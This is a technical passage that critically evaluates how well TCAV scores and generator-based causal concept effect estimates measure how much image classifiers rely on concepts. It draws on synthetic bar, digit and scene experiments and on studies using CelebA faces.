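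Calibration means finding a factor that converts scores into effects. For these five concepts the best single factor is about 4, and multiplying the centred scores by it lowers the error distance to 1.29. The converted scores are still poor predictions. They put the effect of wheels at 1.92 logits when it is 4.0, the effect of road at 1.52 when it is 0.4, and the effect of cars at 1.04 when it is zero. So even with the best factor, these scores fail as a measure of effect size, although they pass the comparison of ranks.

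A fair calibration would take the factor from other classifiers. Rahman and colleagues try this for a different method, a regression of the logit on measured concepts. For classifiers trained to detect a known concept, they divide the concept's effect by its regression coefficient. They then use the median ratio for each concept to predict effects in the melanoma classifiers. They devised this analysis after seeing the main results and call it exploratory. A single ratio is less likely to work for TCAV, because the score cannot exceed 1 however large the effect is.

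### One classifier or several

A researcher can rank several concepts within one classifier, as in the invented example, to see which one the model relies on most. A researcher can also rank several classifiers by how much one concept affects them, which helps with choosing between models, for instance to find the hiring model that gender affects least.

Goyal and colleagues' experiments are mostly of the second kind. In one, they pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and trained four classifiers on datasets that linked the object to bathrooms to different degrees. The exact effects of the object were 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69, and the TCAV scores were 0.72, 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00. Both measures put the classifiers in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But if 0.5 is a neutral score, the scores' distances from neutral are not proportional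 to the effects. Using the first classifier's ratio of effect to distance predicts an effect of about 0.3 for the last classifier, less than half the true value.

This agreement does not establish that TCAV would rank the object correctly against other concepts within any one classifier. TCAV might overrate the object by a similar amount in every classifier, and so rank it above bathroom tiles even if the tiles had a larger effect.

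Scores can also rank the concepts correctly within each classifier but rank the classifiers backwards for one concept. Suppose cars have effects of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0 in three BICYCLE classifiers and TCAV scores of 0.76, 0.70 and 0.64. The scores fall as the effects rise, yet the order within each classifier can be perfect, as long as wheels, rider and road stay above cars in both effect and score, and water stays below.

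Comparisons across classifiers also raise a problem of units. If we multiply all of a network's logits by ten, its effects on the logit become ten times larger, but its TCAV scores stay the same because no derivative changes sign. Rahman and colleagues therefore also divide each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images. For a classifier they had trained on shuffled labels, whose logits barely varied, the largest effect was 0.023 times the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers before the division and 0.47 times after it. The division can change how effects rank across classifiers, but not how they rank within one classifier.

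### Uncertainty, ties and saturated scores

An error bar on the score or the effect may come from resampling the images, refitting the CAVs or retraining the classifier. Resampling the images shows how much the average effect might change with other images of the same kind, if the network and the method of making counterfactuals stayed the same. Rahman and colleagues' intervals for the effect of pigmentation on the melanoma logit extended about 0.72 logits either side on average. Intervals that wide would make it hard to distinguish the effects of road and car in the invented example.

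Training the CAV again with different example images of the concept shows how much the score depends on those examples. The number of class images is a poor guide to this because they all share one CAV, and a small change in its direction can change whether many of them count toward the score. For a score of 0.76 from 100 class images, the standard error would be about 0.04 if the images counted independently.

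Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV scores often fell at first as they added random examples, then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline images, for which the sign of the directional derivative stays unstable. Averaging the scores of several CAVs reduces the variance. However, Schnoor and colleagues note that splitting a fixed number of examples between CAVs makes each CAV noisier, which moves the average score towards 0.5 and could hide a weak concept.

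Retraining shows whether a finding is specific to one network or holds across networks trained the same way. Rahman and colleagues retrained their melanoma classifiers with different random seeds, and the pigmentation effect varied with a standard deviation of 0.73 logits, as much as the image intervals allowed for. This variation matters for a claim that networks trained on these data rely on pigmentation, but not for an audit of a single deployed network. Retraining may also change the order of the concepts. Between networks that differed only in their seed, the average Spearman correlation was 0.88 for the causal effects but 0.32 for the TCAV scores.

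Part of that instability may come from saturation. Rahman and colleagues used Captum with its default settings, and 95.8% of the scores they obtained were exactly 0 or 1. In two of their three network designs, only averaging and a linear step follow the last layer they examined. The gradient at that layer is therefore the same for every image, so the derivative along a concept's direction has the same sign for every image and the score is 0 or 1.

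If the invented scores saturated like this, wheels, rider, road and car might all score 1 and water 0. Spearman's correlation, computed from averaged ranks because of the ties, would then be 0.71, which seems high for a score that only separates water from the other concepts. Order-faithfulness would depend on how the researcher treats ties. Four of the ten pairs are in the right order and six are tied, so the result is 0.4 if a tie counts as a failure, 0.7 if it counts as half, and 1 if the researcher drops tied pairs.

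The rule for breaking ties can decide whether a method passes a test. Rahman and colleagues broke ties in their own version of TCAV by the average cosine between the gradient and the CAV. Captum does not output that cosine, so they broke ties in its scores by the order in which the concepts were listed. With ties broken by list order, pigmentation ranked first by Captum's scores in two of four settings for one classifier trained to detect pigmentation. It would have ranked first in all four if a tie for first place had counted as first.

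## Exact effects in images built to order

A program that generates images can regenerate any of them with one concept changed and every other setting the same. The concept's causal effect is then the difference between the model's outputs on the two images. Researchers tested TCAV on synthetic images before anyone defined the causal concept effect, but they measured accuracy rather than the change in output.

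### Captions and pasted dogs

The paper that introduced TCAV already contains such a test. Kim and colleagues added a caption to the bottom of each picture in a set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They made four training sets with different proportions of wrong captions and trained a network on each. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

To find out whether the networks relied on the picture or the caption, Kim and colleagues tested them on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high, so the networks must have been using the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher in networks trained on less reliable captions, and so was the score for the picture. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. The participants correctly identified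 which of the two concepts mattered more only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues call their reference an approximated ground truth, and it is fairly rough. Accuracy without captions shows only whether the picture is enough on its own. If removing the caption lowers the probability of "cab" from 0.99 to 0.60, the network clearly uses captions, but it still gets the cab right, so its accuracy doesn't change. Unlike most later tests, though, the experiment compares two concepts inside the same network.

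Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger dataset by cutting objects out of one photo collection and pasting them into scenes from another. It has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the first network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would achieve, while the second network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Objects are therefore much more important to the first network. Of the methods they compared, TCAV showed the largest difference in object importance between the two networks.

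Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers on images in which a dog appeared in every bamboo forest. For the first classifier, dogs appeared in no other kind of scene, so a dog was enough to identify the class. For the tenth, dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene and were no help in telling them apart. Yang and Kim then removed the dogs from the bamboo forests in the test set and recorded how far each classifier's accuracy fell. To avoid comparing different scales, they subtracted the tenth classifier's TCAV score for dogs from each classifier's score. These differences tracked the falls in accuracy more closely than those of any other method.

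However, the changes in accuracy form two clusters. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when the dog appeared in at most six kinds of scene, and changed by no more than 2 points when it appeared in seven or more. A method could get a high correlation just by telling these two groups apart.

### Flipping the concept

Goyal and colleagues measure the change in the network's output, which also registers shifts too small to change the predicted class. Their procedure has five steps:

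1. Choose a class and a concept that the program can set separately, such as horizontal bars and the colour red.
2. Decide how often the concept appears in each class of the training images. In a "60/40" set, 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars are red.
3. Train a classifier on these images in the usual way.
4. For every test image, make a second version with the concept switched and everything else the same.
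5. Run the classifier on both versions, subtract the output without the concept from the output with it, and average the differences.

For n test images, this gives

exact effect = (1/n) Σ [f(image with concept) − f(image without concept)]

The order of subtraction matters. Suppose the "horizontal" output for a red horizontal bar is 0.95 and falls to 0.75 when the program recolours the bar green. The output for a green vertical bar is 0.10 and rises to 0.30 when the program recolours it red. Red minus green is 0.20 for both bars, so the effect is 0.20. If we instead subtracted the new output from the original, we would get 0.20 and −0.20, which average to zero, and colour would seem to have no effect.

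The effect is exact in the sense that nobody has to estimate what the counterfactual image looks like, but it is specific to one trained network and one set of test images.

### Bars, objects and digits

Goyal and colleagues started with images that contain a single red or green bar. The class is the bar's orientation, which is always visible, so a network can classify the images without using the colour. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers on each of four sets of images that had different amounts of bias.

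For the harder task of telling bathrooms from showers, they took the scenes and the pasted object from Yang and Kim's materials. They chose this pair of classes because it was the most confusing in the dataset. With pairs that were easier to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object, so its effect was zero. Here they fine-tuned a much larger network that already recognised 365 kinds of place.

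| Images | Concept in first / second class | Exact effect | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (red) | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars (red) | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars (red) | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars (red) | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes (object) | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Scenes (object) | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| Scenes (object) | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
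| Scenes (object) | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

The first class is "horizontal" for bars and "bathroom" for scenes. The original tables also contain estimates from a learned image generator.

The ConExp column for bars gives very little information about the networks. A perfect classifier that ignores colour would output 1 for horizontal bars and 0 for vertical ones. On test images with a 60/40 split, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars would be horizontal, so its ConExp would be 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 for the other three rows. The published values are 0.21, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00, so ConExp barely distinguishes a network with a colour effect of 0.58 from one that ignores colour.

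In the third experiment, the class is a handwritten digit and the concept is its colour. Each digit has its own average colour, and individual images vary around it with a spread of σ. When σ is small, the colour is nearly enough to identify the digit. The effect is the average absolute change in probability across the ten classes, which cannot exceed 0.2. Changing the digit itself gave an average of 0.152.

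| Colour spread σ | Exact effect | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.155 |
| 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.135 | 0.152 |
| 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.152 |
| 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.130 |
| 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.117 |

The TCAV figures in this table can't be ordinary TCAV scores. A share of 0.16 would mean that colour lowers the class score in most images, yet Goyal and colleagues read these figures as overestimates of colour's importance. They must have converted or combined the scores to put them on the effect's scale, but they don't explain how. Only stretching the scale would keep the seven classifiers in the same order, but averaging over classes and colours might change it, so the ranks in this table are less secure than those for bars and scenes.

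### What the rankings are worth

Goyal and colleagues did not compute rank correlations, but their tables contain enough data to compute them. The last column below ranks the classifiers only by how biased their training images were, without using any network. For bars and scenes, the bias is the difference between the two percentages, and for digits a smaller σ means more bias.

| Experiment | Classifiers | TCAV | ConExp | Training bias alone |
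|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits | 7 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Scenes | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Spearman's correlation with the exact effect, using average ranks for ties*

TCAV ranks the classifiers in almost the same order as the causal effects do. The only exceptions are a tie between two of the bar classifiers, a tie between two of the digit classifiers, and one swapped pair of digit classifiers whose effects differ by 0.001.

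But ConExp does even better, although it uses no interventions and no information from inside the network. Ranking the classifiers only by the bias built into their training images would also have worked as well as TCAV or slightly better. In these experiments, classifiers trained on more biased images nearly always relied more on the concept, so any score that tracks the bias ranks them well. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that TCAV detects reliance.

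A fifth bar classifier, which Goyal and colleagues describe separately to show why the causal effect is needed, does not fit the pattern. In its training images 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, but with enough training data the network learned to ignore colour, and the exact effect was zero. Its TCAV score was 1.0. Adding this classifier to the other four lowers Spearman's correlation for the bars from 0.95 to 0.35, because its TCAV score equals that of the classifier that depends most on colour and exceeds those of two others with effects of 0.39 and 0.47. Ranking the five classifiers by training bias alone would still give a correlation of 0.82. The fifth classifier may have had a different amount of training data from the others, so the correlations of 0.35 and 0.82 are only a rough guide.

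Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance throughout, but because of the difference in scale, the tables can't show this where the concept has a real effect.

The results that count against TCAV come from three networks in which colour had zero effect. When red was equally common among horizontal and vertical bars, TCAV correctly gave colour no role. But its score rose with the correlation between colour and orientation in the data, to 0.76 at a 60/40 split and 1.0 at 90/10. TCAV therefore wrongly indicated that the network used colour at 90/10, and probably at 60/40 too. The published table gives no spread for the 0.76, so it is hard to tell whether that score would have passed TCAV's own significance test.

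A maximum score also does not necessarily indicate a strong effect. When only a linear step follows the chosen layer, as in some of the melanoma networks, a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. *E-TCAV* proves that the score then depends on the sign of w · v, not its size, where w is the list of weights for the class and v is the CAV.

If the bar scores came from the network's last hidden layer, a score of 0.76 would mean that about three quarters of the CAVs leaned towards "horizontal". A score of 1.0 would mean that all of them did, even if only very slightly.

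### Correlation in the data and reliance by the network

A concept can correlate with the class in the training images without the network relying on it. Networks often do rely on such concepts, because training rewards using whatever predicts the class. But the reward for using colour is small when something else already predicts the class well, which is probably why the same 60/40 split gave an effect of 0.00 for bars and 0.13 for bathrooms and showers.

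A stronger correlation can go with a smaller effect. The correlation between red and "horizontal" is 0.80 in the 90/10 set, where the effect was zero, and only 0.56 in the 99/50 set, where the effect was 0.39. One possible reason is that green is close to proof of the class in the 99/50 set, where a green bar is vertical 98% of the time, compared with 90% in the 90/10 set.

The effect also depends on the network. On the coloured digits, Goyal and colleagues found that the colour bias affected a ResNet-100, a very deep network, more than two simpler networks. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the class from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the class. When the two colours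 were equally reliable, the larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on it. When the circle was large enough, the network relied more on it even if the square predicted the class more reliably.

Training history has a similar influence. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained networks to recognise shapes whose texture usually matched the class. They then tested them on conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A small convolutional network trained in the normal way classified 88% of these images by texture, compared with 10% for one that had first seen shapes with random textures. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, at 89% and 88%.

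The benefit was not permanent. In another of their experiments, which used photographs, networks first trained on images with an unreliable texture followed that texture in 7% of conflict images. After a single further pass through training images in which the texture was highly predictive, they followed it in 83%. A causal effect measured before fine-tuning may therefore be badly out of date afterwards.

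When two features are perfectly correlated, ordinary testing can't reveal which one a network relies on. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses images of digits whose ink is red exactly when the digit is 5 or more. A network that relies on the digit and one that relies on the ink color give the same answers on all these images. Only an image that breaks the correlation, such as a red 3, can distinguish them.

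The same idea can distinguish a score that tracks reliance from one that tracks correlation. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to test a score related to TCAV in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Their score also uses a CAV and gradients, but it averages the directional derivatives instead of counting positive signs, so it is not capped at 1. They tested it on OpenFlamingo-4B, which takes images and text and produces text.

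The researchers drew images with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, inspired by an earlier synthetic dataset called Elements. They fine-tuned the model on sets of 400 images, at five levels of correlation between feature and label. They measured a feature's effect by comparing the model's average output on test images with and without it, rather than by flipping the feature in individual images. Every combination of the two features was equally common in the 200 test images, so the features were uncorrelated and the difference in average output estimates the causal effect.

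The correlation between score and effect was 0.53 across 800 pairs of values. It was above 0.6 within six of the eight feature pairs, but the score did not track the effect for the other two, left against right and top against bottom. These results slightly overstate how well the score tracks the effect, because Janizek and colleagues renamed the concepts in two of the successful pairs after looking at the top-scoring concepts. For example, they changed "empty" to "loops" and "filled" to "spots".

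They also tried a score that ignores the model's internals and correlates its output with how strongly a separate model, CLIP, associates each image with the concept. This score did slightly better than their own method, much as ConExp beat TCAV on the ranks above.

The results changed when they reversed a correlation. In the training images, one feature always went with the positive label, while a second appeared in 10% of positive images and 90% of negative ones. In the images used to compute the scores, the second feature appeared in 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones. A model that had learned to treat the second feature as a sign of the negative label should still do so, so the correct score is negative. The gradient-based score was negative in 92% of 60 runs, and the purely correlational score in only 18%.

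This is the best evidence in these experiments that gradients along a concept direction carry information about reliance, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that such scores reflect only correlation in the data. However, the 92% may be too high. Janizek and colleagues counted a negative sign as correct based on how they had set up the training, without measuring the effect in that run. The other feature predicted the label perfectly, so some of the models may have ignored the feature being scored, as the network did with the 90/10 bars. For those models, a negative score would wrongly indicate reliance but still be counted as correct.

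### What built images leave untested

Goyal and colleagues vary only one concept in each experiment, so their tables don't test how TCAV ranks concepts within one network. The caption experiment compares two concepts, but it uses only four networks, with accuracy as the reference.

The concepts are also unusually easy to switch on and off. Recolouring a bar changes nothing else, so the isolated and total effects are the same, and the meaning of "not red" is clear. Goyal and colleagues pasted their object at one size and in one place, so a network could have learned to rely on that patch of the image without recognising the object. The exact effect measured there would be correct for that patch but might not carry over to the same object elsewhere in the room. Yang and Kim varied the object's size and position.

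In the strongly biased 99/1 set, only one vertical bar in a hundred is red, so flipping the colours of the test images mostly produces combinations that were rare in training. The change in output is still exact, but some of it may be due to the images being unfamiliar.

Goyal and colleagues set the biases themselves, so their experiments also can't show how often TCAV misleads people in practice. The concept pictures that users collect may contain different correlations from those in the training data. Yang and Kim admit that success on their dataset doesn't guarantee correct results on real images, but argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. That seems right for the false alarm on the 90/10 bars, if the bars are easier than real images. They may be harder than many photographs in one respect, because they contain only two concepts and the correlation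 between them is 0.8.

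## Estimating effects with a generator conditioned on concepts

A program can redraw a bar in another colour, but nobody can recreate the scene, lighting and camera behind a photograph with only one concept changed. Goyal and colleagues therefore train a second network, a generator, to stand in for the process that produces photographs. It turns concept values and random noise into an image. If the generator works as intended, a researcher can produce two versions of an image that differ only in the concept. The classifier under study then scores both versions.

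### A conditional variational autoencoder

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code z, or more exactly into a probability distribution over such codes. The decoder rebuilds the image from a code. In the conditional version, both networks also receive labels, which here are the concept value C and the class label L. For each training image I, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

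E[log p(I | z, C, L)] − KL(q(z | I, C, L) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the image accurately. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution q and a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. It penalizes any information the code carries about the image.

That penalty should separate the concept from everything else. The decoder already gets a bar's colour from C, so storing it in z as well would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Ideally, z ends up holding only what the labels leave out, such as the bar's position. A researcher can then draw a random code from p(z) and decode it with any labels.

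### Two estimators

Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random code z and choose a class label.
2. Decode z twice with that label, once with the concept set to present and once with it set to absent.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the output without the concept from the output with it.
4. Average the differences over many random codes.

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image:

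1. Encode the image, together with its true labels, and sample a code z.
2. Decode z with the concept label flipped and the class label unchanged.
3. Run the classifier on the original photograph and on the generated counterfactual.
4. Subtract as before, with the concept minus without it, and average over the images.

Both need a concept label for every image in the generator's training set, whereas TCAV can work with a few dozen examples. They also need enough images to train the generator. For the bathrooms and showers, Goyal and colleagues had to add photographs from a larger collection.

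Dec-CaCE cannot explain any particular photograph, or a chosen set such as the images that the classifier gets wrong. It also measures the classifier only on generated images, to which the classifier may respond differently. EncDec-CaCE can do both jobs, but it depends on the encoder capturing everything about the photograph except the concept. It also compares a real image with a generated one. If R is the generator's reconstruction of the photograph I with no label changed, and I′ is the counterfactual, then

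f(I) − f(I′) = [f(I) − f(R)] + [f(R) − f(I′)]

The first bracket is the change in output caused by reconstructing the image, which is unrelated to the concept. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, avoid this term by comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction, which is generated from the same latent code.

### Accuracy where the exact effect is known

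On the constructed images, Goyal and colleagues could compare both estimates with the exact effect.

| Images | Concept in first / second class | Exact effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (red) | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars (red) | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bars (red) | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Bars (red) | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Scenes (object) | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
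| Scenes (object) | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| Scenes (object) | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| Scenes (object) | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |

Dec-CaCE is off by 0.03 on average and by about 0.06 at worst. EncDec-CaCE is off by 0.20 on average, and its errors are mostly in one direction. It gives about half the true effect in the strongly biased sets, and for the 99/50 bars it gives 0.04 when the true effect is 0.39. Someone with only that estimate would conclude that the network ignores colour. EncDec-CaCE is better at ranking the classifiers than at estimating the size of the effects, since it puts the four bar classifiers in the right order and swaps one pair of scene classifiers.

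On the coloured digits, both estimators come within 0.005 of the exact effect for all seven classifiers. The generator's design affects accuracy there too. Estimates from a VAE with a convolutional encoder were 8–49% closer to the exact effect than those from a simpler VAE.

Goyal and colleagues don't explain why EncDec-CaCE underestimates the effect so much. Redrawing error is an obvious possible cause, but a constant error can't explain the whole shortfall. Suppose redrawing always adds the same amount s to the output. The estimate is then the true effect minus s for an image with the concept, and the true effect plus s for an image without it. About half of the images in the 99/1 sets have the concept, so s should cancel on average if the test images have the same mix as the training images. The estimate for these sets is still only half the true effect.

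A more likely reason is that the flipped label doesn't fully take effect. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found that a generator can fail to respond to a changed label when the code comes from a real image, even if it responds when the codes are random. The code of a red bar may still carry some redness despite the information penalty, so the decoder produces a bar that isn't properly green. In that case, comparing with the reconstruction, as Dash and colleagues do, wouldn't help, because the counterfactual itself is wrong.

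De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues counter this with extra training that rewards counterfactuals whose new label a separate predictor can recognise. On brain scans with the sex label changed, the predictor's score for telling the sexes apart (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing) rose from about 0.82 to 0.99. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses different predictors for training and grading, because grading with the same one would be unfair to other methods.

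### How a generator inherits the confounding

Even a perfect generator can give the wrong effect. Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) prove in *CausalGAN* that the best possible generator under their training objective draws images from the data's distribution for the given labels. Anything the labels leave out therefore varies with the concept in the generated images as it does in the data, so the estimate can include its effect as well as the concept's.

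Suppose we train a generator on the 100 invented street photographs and condition it only on a car label. It will put bicycles in 90% of its pictures with cars and 10% of those without, as in the photographs. For the classifier that responds only to bicycles, Dec-CaCE would then be 0.64, the same as ConExp. The estimate is as confounded as a comparison with no intervention, even though the generator accurately reproduces the photographs' pattern.

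Supplying a bicycle label as well fixes this, because both images in a pair then have a bicycle or neither does. This is presumably much of the benefit that Goyal and colleagues get from conditioning on the class label. For a perfect generator, their average works out as

Dec-CaCE = Σ_l P(L = l) · (E[f | C = 1, L = l] − E[f | C = 0, L = l])

which is backdoor adjustment for the class label. So the generator corrects for the labels it receives and for nothing else. If an average is all one wants, one could get the same figure by comparing red and green bars within each orientation, with no generator. A generator is more useful for single images and for combinations that are rare in the data.

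This also makes the accuracy of Dec-CaCE less impressive. In the constructed images, the class was the only thing correlated with the concept, and the generator received the class label. In street photographs, cars are correlated with shop fronts, kerbs and weather, which usually have no labels to give the generator.

Kocaoglu and colleagues use CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, to show the difference between conditioning on a label and intervening on it. When they condition on "moustache" and let the other labels follow the data, their generator produces only men. When they intervene to set the moustache label and leave gender alone, it produces men and women with moustaches. The intervention works because gender has its own label. It also requires the generator to produce kinds of faces that are missing from its training data, and nobody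 can check those against real ones.

Real generators are also imperfect, and correlation makes them worse. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that when factors such as foot size and body height are correlated, a model that represents them separately cannot achieve the best possible fit to the data. Training therefore favours models that mix them. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that generating counterfactuals gets harder as confounding increases. It measures confounding as twice the mutual information between two attributes (the information that one gives about the other). By that measure, colour and orientation have 0.06 bits of confounding in the 60/40 bars and 1.84 bits in the 99/1 bars. But the measure does not fully predict failure, since EncDec-CaCE did worst on the 99/50 bars, which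 have only 0.56 bits.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, measured this kind of leakage in chest X-rays. They changed lung size while holding fixed the label for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. According to a separate predictor, the fluid finding still flipped in about 30% of the images. The predictor makes some errors, but it disagreed with the fluid label only 7% of the time when they set that label directly. An audit using these images would attribute some of the fluid's effect to lung size.

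Newer generators have this problem too. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, produce much sharper pictures than older VAEs. (Rahman and colleagues use one for their skin images.) To make the labels take effect, researchers usually exaggerate the difference between the model's noise prediction with the labels and its prediction without them:

guided prediction = (1 − ω) · prediction without labels + ω · prediction with labels

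A weight ω above 1 strengthens all the labels, including those that weren't changed. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) show that changing one attribute this way can exaggerate others that should have stayed the same, which they call attribute amplification. They reduce it by giving the changed attributes and the fixed ones separate weights. They note that the extra training with predictors, which makes flipped labels take effect in VAEs, can also cause amplification.

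### Two diagnostic tests

Since nobody knows the exact effect in a photograph, Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. One uses the class label itself as the concept. A reasonably accurate classifier must change its output when a 3 becomes a 7, so a small estimated effect means that the generator hasn't learned how the label affects the image. The other adds a random dummy concept, unrelated to the class, to each image with probability 0.5. Its estimated effect should be close to zero.

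They report both tests for the coloured digits. Changing the digit gave the effect of 0.152 mentioned earlier, fairly close to the limit of 0.2 (or 0.18, if they used their formula as printed). The dummy gave 0.003. Dec-CaCE overstated the effect of colour on the same digits by roughly the same amount, so the dummy may be a fair gauge of the noise in these estimates.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't make an estimate correct. The class label is probably the easiest concept for a generator to learn, because it determines most of what the picture shows. The dummy is independent of everything, so no correlated concept can distort its estimated effect. A generator that made no use of the dummy label would give an estimate of exactly zero and pass.

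The tests also have not been shown to detect a bad estimate. Both estimators were accurate on the digits, and there are no reported test results for the bars or scenes, where EncDec-CaCE failed. A harder null test would use a concept that correlates strongly with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore. The network trained on 90/10 bars was such a case, but Goyal and colleagues give no generator estimate for it.

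### Blonde hair and a second generator

Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell men from women in real photographs from CelebA, using subsets in which blonde hair was more common among the women. As a reference they used StarGAN, a network that alters a photograph to match a list of desired attributes. StarGAN changes hair colour convincingly.

| Blonde women / men | StarGAN | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
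|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

EncDec-CaCE now looks like the better estimator. It is always within 0.01 of the StarGAN estimate, while Dec-CaCE is higher in every row, by up to 0.089. But the StarGAN estimate is also EncDec-style, because it compares a real photograph with a redrawn one. The table doesn't show whether redrawn faces keep some trace of their original hair colour, as redrawn bars may have done. If they do, the EncDec-CaCE and StarGAN estimates would both be too low, and Dec-CaCE could be closest to the truth.

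Agreement between the two generators rules out some errors, since a fault in only one of them, such as the VAE's blurriness, would probably have made their estimates differ. But both could learn the same error from the same photographs. If blonde celebrities tend to wear more makeup and neither generator has a makeup label, both may add a little makeup along with the blonde hair. Their estimates would then agree, even though part of the estimated effect would be due to makeup.

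The choice of reference also changes how well TCAV appears to do. Spearman's correlation between the TCAV scores and the effects is 0.82 with StarGAN as the reference and 0.97 with Dec-CaCE. The two references give the same ranking of the classifiers by their reliance on blonde hair, except that the 98/2 and 95/5 classifiers swap places. Under either reference, ConExp ranks the five classifiers slightly better than TCAV, as it did on the constructed images.

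### Attractiveness, makeup and a causal graph

Bjøru and colleagues compared several concepts within one classifier. They trained a network to predict CelebA's "attractive" label and used StarGAN to alter the faces. Their causal graph of the face includes age, gender and makeup, with arrows leading to features such as eyebrows, nose and smile. In this graph, gender influences makeup, which influences whether the eyebrows look arched and the nose looks pointy.

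A graph alone can't determine what would have happened to a particular person. The model also needs rules for how each concept depends on its causes. In Bjøru and colleagues' model for a different classifier, grey hair depends on age and gender, and there are 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no causes into a yes-or-no result. They discarded implausible rules, such as having grey hair when young but not when old, and kept five. They then chose the share of people who follow each rule to fit the data. In the fitted model, 77% of people would not go grey at any age. This figure reflects how rare grey hair is among celebrities and is not a finding about hair in general.

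Instead of an average change in output, they calculate a probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(prediction would be y′ if C were set to c′ | C is c and prediction is y)

For one photograph, they set the concept to its new value and list the combinations of values that the attributes it affects might then take. StarGAN redraws the face for each combination, and the classifier labels each version. The probability of sufficiency is the total probability of the combinations for which the label changes. For a group, they average this probability over its members.

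The probability of sufficiency can differ greatly from CaCE. Suppose a concept raises the probability of "attractive" from 0.45 to 0.55 in every photograph. CaCE is 0.10, but every decision changes, so the probability of sufficiency is 1. If another concept raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.45, CaCE is 0.40 and the probability of sufficiency is 0. The probability of sufficiency also measures change in only one direction. Among faces already classified as unattractive, a concept that further lowers the probability of "attractive" scores 0, the same as a concept that has no effect.

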